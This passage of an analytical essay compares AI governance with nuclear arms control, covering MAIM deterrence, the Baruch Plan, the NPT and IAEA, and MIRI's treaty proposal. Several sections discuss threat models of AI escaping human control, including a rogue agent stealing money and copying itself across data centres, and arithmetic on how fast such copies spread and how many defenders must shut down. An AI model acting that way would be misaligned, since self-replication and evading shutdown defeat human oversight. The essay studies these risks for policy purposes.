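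Others doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. A RAND researcher, writing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds MAIM useful and thought-provoking but says its basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. MIRI also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect cyberattacks to suffice and consider missiles probably unnecessary. Their model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. By most estimates it wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. This delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching, and the programme was still the main American justification for the war of 2026. A delay may be enough for MAIM, since Hendrycks and his co-authors speak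 of postponing superintelligence, but a government that loses only a few months may try again behind better defences.

The Iranian case also illustrates the danger of escalation. When a data centre fails, its owners must guess whether someone attacked it, who did so and what will come next. Under MAIM, the governments making those guesses would have nuclear weapons. The proposed remedies are the published ladder of responses, the remote sites, and more investment in cyberattacks so that governments need not use missiles. These would reduce misunderstanding between governments that want to avoid war. They would do less if one side concluded that it was about to lose permanently, and fear of such a loss is what leads governments to sabotage each other's AI projects under MAIM.

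Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation, as analysts of MAD did in the Cold War, and not recommending attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by restating their reasoning that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. The urge to sabotage will therefore exist anyway, they argue, and the right measures could turn it into something more stable. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the idea reckless, and it puts pressure on critics to say what they think Washington and Beijing would do otherwise, but it does not establish that the result would be stable.

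### Keeping AI from rogue actors

Deterrence is of little use against terrorists who are willing to die, so for such groups the strategy is to limit their capabilities rather than influence their intentions. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, companies would guard their model weights, and publicly available models would refuse to help with weapons.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have more modest aims than their nuclear language suggests. They want security good enough to defeat a well-financed terrorist group. They also want an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist, since no government can recall weights once they are public. They do not try to stop China from having advanced AI or ask American companies to make their weights safe from the best foreign intelligence services. They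 argue that security at that level would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers the companies depend on.

The strategy's best historical evidence is a case in which one rival helped another out of self-interest. When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left enriched uranium and chemical weapons poorly guarded, and the United States, for its own safety, set up the Nunn-Lugar programme to help secure them. By the same reasoning, China should want to know where its AI chips are, and the United States should want China to know. Of all the strategy's parallels, this one needs the fewest assumptions about AI, because it requires only that both governments fear terrorists more than they value the chance to embarrass each other.

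The third part of the strategy, competitiveness, draws least on nuclear history. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the West, so Western countries should learn to make their own. They should also build more drones and pass laws that make a person or company responsible for each AI agent. Stockpiling chips is somewhat at odds with deterrence, because a government that does so for its economy also acquires the means for the kind of project its rivals have promised to sabotage. Much then depends on whether inspectors can distinguish economic use of the chips from such a project.

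### The Baruch Plan

States will probably need institutions to cooperate on any of this, and nuclear history includes one famous failure and one qualified success.

An early attempt at international control failed while the United States was still the only nuclear power. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how atomic energy could be controlled internationally. The committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspecting national programmes would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could keep their power stations under licence, and the authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use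 in a weapon. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) quotes his opening: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Baruch's version was friendlier to business, letting private companies keep mining and refining. It was also tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United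 States gave up so little early on that it could abandon the plan and lose almost nothing.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish offenders under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States was never going to agree, because it was the only country with any bombs to destroy. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

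Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust between them had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 neither expected a deal. The Americans kept negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviets for propaganda and whatever they could learn about the American programme. Both kept working on weapons throughout. A 2025 RAND report by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, puts more weight on Soviet suspicion of the plan itself.

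These accounts are compatible. A fairer offer might have succeeded if Baruch's changes caused the plan to fail, but if it would have failed anyway for other reasons, then even Oppenheimer's version probably would have too, since it also left the Americans with their bombs while the authority was being set up. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, with much thinner evidence from the Soviet side, so nobody can be very sure. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the episode as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be good for humanity. It contrasts this with the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the same two rivals accepted limits on their missiles.

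### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty that did last, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, required much less. It opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970, and recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they may have civilian nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

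Hatz writes that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. By then neither had a monopoly left to protect, and both would have been worse off if a dozen more countries got the bomb.

Their explanation is more convincing than one based on fairness, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty is plainly unequal too. In 1946 the inequality was between the two powers whose agreement mattered most, whereas in 1968 it was between those two powers and nearly every other country. The two powers could offer the other countries reactors and protection, and could also put considerable pressure on them.

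If this is right, AI today may be closer to nuclear weapons in 1946 than in 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues consider a comparable agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability between them would mean and what they would gain from restraint. This makes the argument over MAIM important, because Hendrycks and his co-authors in effect claim that mutual vulnerability already exists, which would supply the condition that the 1968 treaty needed. That condition is missing if their critics are right that the threat of sabotage is not credible.

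Zaidi and Dafoe describe another difference that would remain even then. Once a state can be sure of striking back after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so the superpowers could reach a point where they had enough. Nobody has found such a point for AI. A government that expects each improvement to bring a further advantage has less reason to accept a freeze.

### Inspectors for atoms, and perhaps for AI

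The IAEA checks that members of the treaty keep their promises. It began work in 1957, before the treaty existed and five years after the United Nations dissolved the commission to which Baruch had spoken. It owns no mines and runs no power stations. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. They aim to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to react. The agency cannot punish anyone itself. It reports to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies.

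Inspections have failed when a country cheated outside its declared sites. In the 1980s Iraq pursued a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the programme's extent became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then negotiated wider rights of access, which countries may accept or decline. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on the Baruch Plan, describes the whole system as a set of "partial measures" and suggests that such targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Similarly, Hendrycks and his co-authors class the Baruch Plan as a high degree of control and the IAEA as a medium one, and consistently recommend the medium.

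In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed something like an IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would have the power to inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. It would cover only projects above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, so that smaller projects were left alone. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example to follow, according to AI Frontiers.

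Inspectors under the proposal would in one respect have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. An IAEA inspector mostly needs to know how much material there is and whether it has moved. An AI inspector would also have to judge whether a system is safe, which depends on how it will behave in untested circumstances. Some scholars in Hatz's survey also point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, and many would combine parts of several institutions instead of copying one.

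Some proposals borrow more from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain than from its inspections. Hatz describes "NPT+", by Emery-Xu and colleagues, under which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits with the rest. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have a group of states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Both depend on offering countries something in return for restraint. A country that gave up the bomb could still have nuclear electricity, and a country that gives up building the most powerful AI will want to know that it can still use someone else's, on terms that will not change after the next US election. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, puts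 more hope in the moral stigma attached to nuclear weapons and in the experts who supplied the knowledge behind safeguards. A stigma against dangerous AI would take fewer resources than a treaty, although the nuclear stigma drew on the memory of Hiroshima.

### What has to stay in human hands

All of these schemes act on people or on things people own. The position therefore assumes that people will keep control of two of the four steps, building and spreading. It assumes that building a leading model will still require chips, sites and money that only governments and large companies can assemble, and that a model will reach new places only if someone sells, steals or publishes it.

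Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI could improve without people. They fear that states will hand AI research over to AI, and they want the threat of sabotage to prevent this. Their strategy considers terrorists who use AI for their own plans, but also an AI agent that someone deliberately releases and that then acts for itself. Such an agent might steal money and set up copies of itself in scattered data centres, so its spread would not depend on people either. The strategy aims to prevent that release because afterwards, they write, "there may be no wrestling back control".

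## The case that AI is more dangerous because it may spread and improve without people

Hendrycks and his co-authors treat an AI system that spreads by itself as a disaster their strategy has to prevent. Other writers make that possibility central to their comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, and conclude that nuclear weapons are less dangerous because they cannot copy or improve themselves.

### From Good and Joy to Harari and Raskin

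In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Toby Ord, who quotes Good in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a sequence in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research, among other things.

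*Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay by Bill Joy for the magazine Wired, compares a similar danger with nuclear weapons. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared robots, engineered organisms and nanobots, which are machines on the scale of molecules. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but "one bot can become many". Such technologies would need no large plants or rare materials such as uranium, which has to be mined, and anyone can copy the ideas behind them. Joy was not much afraid of software that copies itself. He had worked on computer networks for much of his career and thought that such a program could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. That was reasonable in 2000, when such a program could do only what its author had written into it, but people now worry about software that could work out for itself what to do next.

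The best-known version of the comparison comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* in April 2023 that "nukes cannot invent more powerful nukes", while AI "can make exponentially more powerful AI". He was probably not the first to put it this way. Earlier that year, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign against the harms of social media, were giving a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. It contained almost the same line about nukes, and they called Harari a friend. Harris recalls in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed that the talk grew out of conversations with leading people in AI in January 2023.

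In these early versions, people were still in charge. Harris and Raskin pointed to language models that could generate their own training data, and they thought AI would strengthen every other arms race because people could use it to develop, for instance, better biological weapons. They expressly set aside the scenario in which AI escapes control. Harari worried mainly about language. He thought AI would flood politics with invented stories and false intimacy, and called it a weapon of mass destruction against "our mental and social world". He wanted governments to control the people making AI by requiring companies to test powerful tools before releasing them, as drug companies must test medicines. He urged governments to act quickly because AI could help make stronger AI, but he did not suggest that this would make control impossible.

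Harari has since shifted his emphasis from AI's speed to its independence. In September 2023, he told a London audience that atom bombs could not make decisions (Fortune, 2023). He also told an audience in Japan that AI can invent new weapons and military strategies (Keio University, *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, 2025). At Davos in 2026, he compared AI to a knife that can "invent new kinds of knives", according to the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva.

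Raskin repeated the line in 2026, in *The race no one can win*, an episode of the podcast Masters of Scale: "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI". He said AI companies are trying to automate programming first because a system that can program can do AI research, and an automated researcher can build a better automated researcher. Whoever automated that research first, he said, might gain a runaway lead, and could then break into every rival's computers and shut down its AI. On this account, the prospect of self-improvement both drives the race and makes it dangerous.

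Raskin's evidence was that people inside the companies had told him they hardly write code any more, but he also said that they direct the AI that writes it. That means AI is being improved with much less human labour, which is still some way from none. The vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. Ord, for example, deliberately uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from cases in which people do almost all the work to cases in which AI does most of it. In that broad sense, the term already describes what AI companies do, and Raskin's sentence is plainly true. The fear that AI will stop depending on people concerns only the far end of the range.

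### Yudkowsky's ten reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, has argued for about two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He once posted a list of ten "obvious" reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all intellectual work, is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Each reason is a statement about nuclear weapons, and the contrast with AI is only implied.

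| | Yudkowsky's statement about nuclear weapons, in paraphrase | What the contrast with AI concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They are not more intelligent than humanity | Dependence on people |
| 2 | They do not copy themselves | Dependence on people |
| 3 | They do not improve themselves | Dependence on people |
| 4 | Scientists know how they work | Understanding |
| 5 | Designers can calculate the yield before a test | Understanding |
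| 6 | Even a full exchange between two powers would leave some people alive | Scale of harm |
| 7 | A full exchange could hardly happen by accident, with nobody having decided on it | Dependence on people |
| 8 | The materials and factories are fairly easy to spot | Visibility |
| 9 | Making one does not let the maker deploy 100,000 straight afterwards | Dependence on people, in part |
| 10 | Humanity knows they are dangerous, and politicians take them seriously | Politics |

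Half the points on the list concern whether AI depends on people. Superior intelligence is one of them because it is supposed to explain how an AI could manage without human help. The point about 100,000 copies is only partly about this, because a company that has finished training a model could run a great many copies at once even if no AI ever did anything unasked.

Copies of the list have seventeen points, and most of the later ones are about politics and attitudes. One is that dozens of venture-funded companies are not competing to build bigger private bombs. Raskin makes much the same point when he asks his listeners to imagine eight private companies racing to make the most powerful bomb. Another point on the list is that eminent physicists do not laugh at the idea that a nuclear arsenal might be dangerous.

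Yudkowsky's comparison is too favorable to nuclear weapons in places. The Bikini test of 1954 showed that designers could badly misjudge a weapon's yield, and the false alarm of 1983 ended well partly because of Petrov's judgment. His claim that politicians ignore the danger of AI is also out of date, since a British prime minister has asked the world to agree that people must keep control of AI. Politicians may still do too little about the danger.

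The reasons about dependence on people do not go out of date in this way. Even if governments took AI entirely seriously and scientists understood it far better, a system able to copy itself would still be harder to contain than a warhead, just as measles still spreads although virologists understand it very well. But these reasons apply to an AI that does not yet exist, and the list includes no evidence that anyone will build one.

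### The argument step by step

Harari, Raskin and Yudkowsky present contrasts more often than arguments. Written out in full, the reasoning behind the contrasts is roughly this:

1. People have kept the nuclear danger within limits because building, spreading, improving and using the weapons all require people, whom governments can watch, deter, pay or arrest.
2. Advanced AI could take at least one of these steps without people.
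3. Controls that work on people cannot stop a step that no person takes.

Therefore, controls that work on people would not be enough to keep advanced AI within limits.

The claim about nuclear weapons is empirical, and the slow spread of the bomb supports it fairly well. But dependence on people is only part of the explanation. Fissile material is hard to make for physical reasons, which is partly why so many people have to be involved, and the world has also had some luck with accidents and false alarms.

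Whether advanced AI could spread and improve without people is also an empirical question, and most of the disagreement is about it. Tests of self-replication and evidence about AI's part in AI research are both relevant, but neither can settle what later systems will do. Evidence that a system can do one is also not evidence that it can do the other, and the frightening case is a system that can do both. If an AI could improve itself but not spread, it would remain in a data centre, where its owners might still switch it off. A system that could spread but not improve would resemble a computer worm, which security companies have long experience of fighting.

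The third premise is close to true by definition, but people can easily read too much into it. If an AI copies itself to another computer with no person involved, there is nobody to arrest for the copying. But a government could have stopped whoever trained the AI, or whoever supplied the chips, beforehand.

The second and third premises alone imply that controls on people would not be enough, even if the world survived the nuclear age by pure luck. All three premises are needed to show that what kept nuclear weapons in check would be missing for AI. The stronger claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons also needs a fourth premise, that an AI acting alone could do at least as much harm as a nuclear war and is likely enough to do it. Yudkowsky believes this and suggests it in his sixth reason. But someone could accept the first three premises and expect self-spreading AI to be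 an expensive nuisance, which is what Joy thought about self-copying programs.

### Measuring spread without people

Physicists describe anything that multiplies by its multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of successors each unit produces. In a nuclear reactor the units are neutrons, and operators keep k at exactly 1 so that the reaction neither grows nor dies out. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infections and call it the reproduction number.

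A warhead left alone has k = 0 because it will never produce another warhead. People have built tens of thousands of them, and one country's bomb has often prompted a rival to build its own. So k must count only copies made without human help if it is to measure dependence on people. An open-weight model that a million people download still has k = 0 by this measure if it never copies itself.

Suppose that 100 copies of an AI are running on computers where nobody has authorised them, and that each sets up k further copies on average before somebody finds it and shuts it down. The expected size of the nth generation is then 100 × kⁿ. These values of k are invented for illustration:

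| k | Copies in the 50th generation |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.9 | Fewer than one |
| 1 | 100 |
| 1.1 | About 11,700 |

A small difference in k decides whether the AI dies out or takes over more and more machines. Individual copies would behave almost identically at k = 0.9, where the AI dies out, and k = 1.1, where it spreads, so an investigator who examined one copy might not be able to tell which case it was. The speed depends on the length of a generation. Fifty generations take seven weeks if a copy needs a day to set up its successors, and about four years if it needs a month.

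Averages leave out chance, which matters when there are few copies. If successors appear at random and independently, then at k = 1.1 the line descending from a single copy dies out about four times in five. With 100 copies at the start, it is extremely unlikely that every line dies out. An escape could still do harm with k below 1, since at k = 0.9 the original 100 copies and all their successors would add up to about 1,000.

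Defenders do not have to catch every copy to stop the spread. If each copy would otherwise set up 1.5 more, shutting down 40 per cent of them before they reproduce brings k down to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. If each would set up ten, defenders would have to catch more than 90 per cent. Controls on computers might be enough even if controls on people were not. A company that rents out chips can check what is running on them and switch them off without knowing who is responsible.

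The value of k would fall as the easy targets ran out and defenders learned what to look for. But it might rise if the AI got better at finding new machines and avoiding detection. An ordinary worm cannot improve in this way. This is why people who fear AI that spreads usually also fear AI that improves.

Similar arithmetic applies to improvement. If each round of AI research yields 90% of the previous round's gain, the total gain levels off at ten times the first round's. If each round yields slightly more than the last, the total keeps growing, though a shortage of chips or electricity might stop it.

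### But a nuclear explosion is a chain reaction

One objection is that nuclear weapons also involve something that multiplies without people. Once a bomb is detonated, each fission releases two or three neutrons on average, and some of these split more nuclei. Inside the core, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, called k, is well above 1, so the reaction grows without anyone directing it.

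Atomic Archive's *Time of Reaction* puts one generation of the chain reaction at about ten billionths of a second, the time a neutron needs to cross a lump of uranium the size of a baseball, and the whole explosion at about eighty generations, or roughly a microsecond. If the number of neutrons doubled with each generation, one neutron would become about 10²⁴ (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) by the end, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

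The chain reaction then ends, because the energy it releases blows the core apart. As the material expands, more neutrons escape without hitting anything and the reaction stops early, according to the official American account of the bomb project, reproduced in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter XII. The Work On The Atomic Bomb*. At that point, k has fallen below 1. Much of the skill in designing a bomb lies in holding the core together long enough for a useful share of the material to split.

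The objection therefore confuses neutrons, which multiply inside a bomb's core for a microsecond, with warheads, which do not multiply and are destroyed when they explode. For a bomb to resemble the AI that Yudkowsky fears, its explosion would have to start a process that continued outside the core.

During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and keep spreading through the air. This is probably the closest thing in nuclear history to a weapon that spreads by itself. According to Joy, a revised calculation reduced the estimated danger to about three in a million, and Teller later said he had ruled it out entirely. Yudkowsky mentions the episode in the longer version of his list as an example of scientists who took a frightening idea seriously and calculated the risk. The physicists knew the relevant laws well enough to do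 this before the first test, but nobody can calculate k for an AI system that has not been built yet, or say with confidence how it would change if defenders fought back.

Exponential growth can do great damage before it reaches a limit. This answers a broader version of the objection, which is that nothing grows exponentially for long. A bomb does blow itself apart, bacteria in a dish run out of food, and AI would run out of chips. But the chain reaction in the Hiroshima bomb lasted only about a microsecond and still destroyed the city, and an AI limited only by the supply of chips could still spread to every suitable computer in the world.

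### Why they still want a nuclear-style treaty

Many people who hold this view rely on nuclear treaties as a precedent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, whoever built it, and they want an international ban. MIRI credits its Technical Governance Team with helping on a draft treaty for the book's online supplement. Members of that team have also published a related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which describes how a coalition led by the United States and China might halt the most dangerous work, possibly for decades.

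The proposal's main limit is on the size of training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. The coalition would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times as many operations. People could go on using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

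To enforce this, governments would find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first check the sites in person. Eventually, devices built into the chips might report whether the owner was training a new model or only running an existing one. If a country stayed outside the coalition or cheated, members would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and might then disrupt the country's AI project by other means.

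Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea, because better methods reduce the compute a given ability requires. They use a 2024 estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. If progress continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Sudden discoveries worry them more than steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of progress.

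MIRI's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, another page of the supplement, cites nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties as precedents for verification, and accepts that states might have to use military force against a government determined to continue. It says that "this method has worked before" and that humanity has done "a pretty good job" of managing nuclear proliferation for eighty years. It suggests that another eighty years without superintelligence might be enough.

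Raskin, too, takes hope from the Cold War. He says that about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, in the early 1980s, and that it depressed President Reagan and helped make disarmament talks possible. He credits the film with leading to agreements at Reykjavik. The 1986 summit there ended without an agreement, but a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles followed a year later. Raskin expects governments to cooperate on AI out of self-interest once they see that they are not building a weapon they can control.

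### Whether this is consistent

Even if AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons because it may not need people, inspectors, sanctions and threats, which all work on people, could still contain it if governments use them early enough. Training a leading AI model still requires people who can get hold of thousands of chips, so a treaty can stop the work at that step even if it could do little later. Scher and colleagues say that governments must act before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once one existed, governments would have to control who ran it as well as who trained new ones, which would take much more intrusive measures. The same applies to AI that can do a large part of AI research, since it might find ways to train powerful models with fewer chips.

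So there is no contradiction, and the argument that AI depends on people even explains the urgency. But this answer works only while people are still needed to build the next system. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If AI systems acquired those skills, inspectors could interview every human expert and still miss the research. The limits on chips would last longer, because automated researchers would need chips too.

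Sources also partly disagree about how easy AI is to monitor. Yudkowsky counts it in nuclear weapons' favour that their materials and factories are fairly easy to spot, which implies that AI's are not. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because advanced chips are expensive, specialised and needed in large numbers. Both can be right if AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons but can still be monitored for now. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring could become harder, since future training methods might need less compute and governments might build secret data centres once they understood what was at stake.

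MIRI's appeal to eighty years of success is harder to defend. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which is a good result by the standards of arms control. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even one superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so limiting it to nine countries would not be enough. The supplement mentions the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement, but the war of 2026 over the same programme suggests that governments may have to use force more than once. Nuclear history gives good evidence that states can inspect one another and slow the spread of a weapon, but no evidence that they can prevent every failure.

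MIRI replies that the incentives would be different, because a government that builds a bomb gains something, while one that builds superintelligence would die with everyone else. Leaders who understood this would not want to cheat. But MIRI admits that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction might be reckless enough to try. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such an agreement. The treaty therefore depends on persuading governments of the claim that is most in dispute, although Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough.

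Joy thought nuclear weapons had been relatively easy to monitor, because tests were conspicuous, instruments could detect radioactivity, and military work was reasonably separate from civilian work. His model of restraint was the American decision to give up biological weapons, a precedent that fits self-copying technology better than the nuclear one does. He said the United States saw that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then duplicate them easily, so it was safer not to create them at all. Scher and colleagues reason in almost exactly the same way. The 1972 convention that followed banned biological weapons internationally, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret programme for nearly twenty years.

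## The case that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon

Joy and Yudkowsky think nuclear weapons are the lesser danger. Other critics object that the nuclear comparison makes AI look like a weapon. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses across the economy, like electricity, and they expect rules designed for bombs to suit it badly. Both groups find the analogy misleading, but they want nearly opposite policies. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superintelligence outright, because it may not need people to spread or grow more harmful. The general-purpose camp mostly wants lighter controls than those on nuclear weapons, because AI is useful almost everywhere. Both could be right about the technology, since something with thousands of uses might also be able to spread by itself.

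### Uses everywhere

A June 2025 essay in AI Frontiers makes the most direct case, giving three reasons not to use nuclear non-proliferation as a framework for AI. AI has a far wider range of uses than nuclear technology, it has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as they withhold fissile material, and it brings strategic advantage by degrees.

Fission has peaceful uses too, but nuclear power provides less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and arguments about it usually involve the bomb. Most uses of AI, by contrast, are likely to be commercial, and even armed forces can use it for much besides weapons, including intelligence, logistics and maintenance. A government that keeps enriched uranium from another country denies it a bomb and perhaps one source of electricity. Withholding advanced AI also denies that country new medicines, cheaper software and many other benefits, which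 gives it far more reason to smuggle the technology or build its own.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that nuclear technology has a fairly clear border between peaceful and military work. The United States has energy agreements with nearly fifty countries on the principle that they receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no such border. A system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's mass emails could write disinformation just as easily. Klyman and Piliero overstate the contrast a little, because France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. But inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, and they have no similar way to measure how close a chemistry question comes to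 helping someone make a nerve agent.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons". Training a model may take a supercomputer, but companies design the applications for mass use. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of bomb materials, while AI is intangible, and Afina and Lewis think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain. Scher and colleagues also fear that dangerous models would be hard to contain once they exist, and conclude that nobody should build them. The two groups disagree mainly over whether a catastrophe is likely. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that no hard scientific evidence pointed to one. If they were wrong, the difficulty of containing AI would be a reason for alarm.

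AI Frontiers also plays down the fear that AI will teach unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction. It describes AI as one factor among several, such as an increase in physics PhDs, and notes that governments do not regulate advanced degrees as they do weapons. This is the weakest part of the essay. A nuclear weapons designer takes perhaps ten years to train fully, and can refuse the work or report the employer. Anyone can copy an open-weight model once it is online, and Klyman and Piliero note that removing its safeguards is easy and cheap.

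### What a first bomb is worth

The argument about strategic value is that a state's first nuclear bomb transforms its position, even if the bomb is crude. As evidence, AI Frontiers cites the Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 on Iran, which had no bomb. An old machine gun or aircraft carrier has no such effect. Neither does an old AI model, because a model's strategic value depends on how well it performs compared with everyone else's.

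Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the value of a nuclear arsenal jumps with the first warhead and levels off once the state has enough of them. The value of AI would instead rise steadily.

Because AI has no jump, a government that keeps its rival a year behind denies it a year's progress and not the technology itself, so non-proliferation achieves much less than it does with bombs. AI Frontiers stresses this point. The missing plateau, by contrast, makes it harder for rivals to agree on a limit.

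The contrast is also less sharp than the graph suggests. A bomb that fits on a missile is worth more than one too heavy for any missile, and North Korea kept building bombs after its first. AI Frontiers also concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it considers the idea ambiguous and unproven.

AI could also produce a jump in a less exotic way. As it steadily improves at finding new computers, the average number of copies that each copy sets up, k, could rise past 1. Gradual progress in ability therefore does not guarantee gradual effects.

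### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

Some critics keep a nuclear comparison but liken AI to a different part of nuclear danger, nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, and harvests would fail in countries that no bomb had touched. In their February 2024 CISAC essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack liken AI to these "uncertain and complex cascades". They were thinking of harms already under way, such as disinformation.

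The comparison with nuclear winter is better at showing how AI's harm could pass from one system to another than how quickly it would develop. A nuclear winter would begin soon after the war, and no government could remove the smoke, whereas a country that notices its politics deteriorating over ten years has some chance to respond. People sometimes take the comparison to mean that AI's harm is slow and cumulative, but the philosopher Kasirzadeh has a better term for that, "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually wear down institutions. She contrasts this with a "decisive" takeover by an uncontrollable AI.

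It also implies, though Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack probably did not intend this, that nuclear winter is in one respect more like the AI Yudkowsky fears than a warhead is. People would have to start the war, but nobody would order the resulting famine or be able to stop it.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, bases a forecast on the argument about generality. They argue that AI is a tool, and that people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call AI normal but still consider it important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

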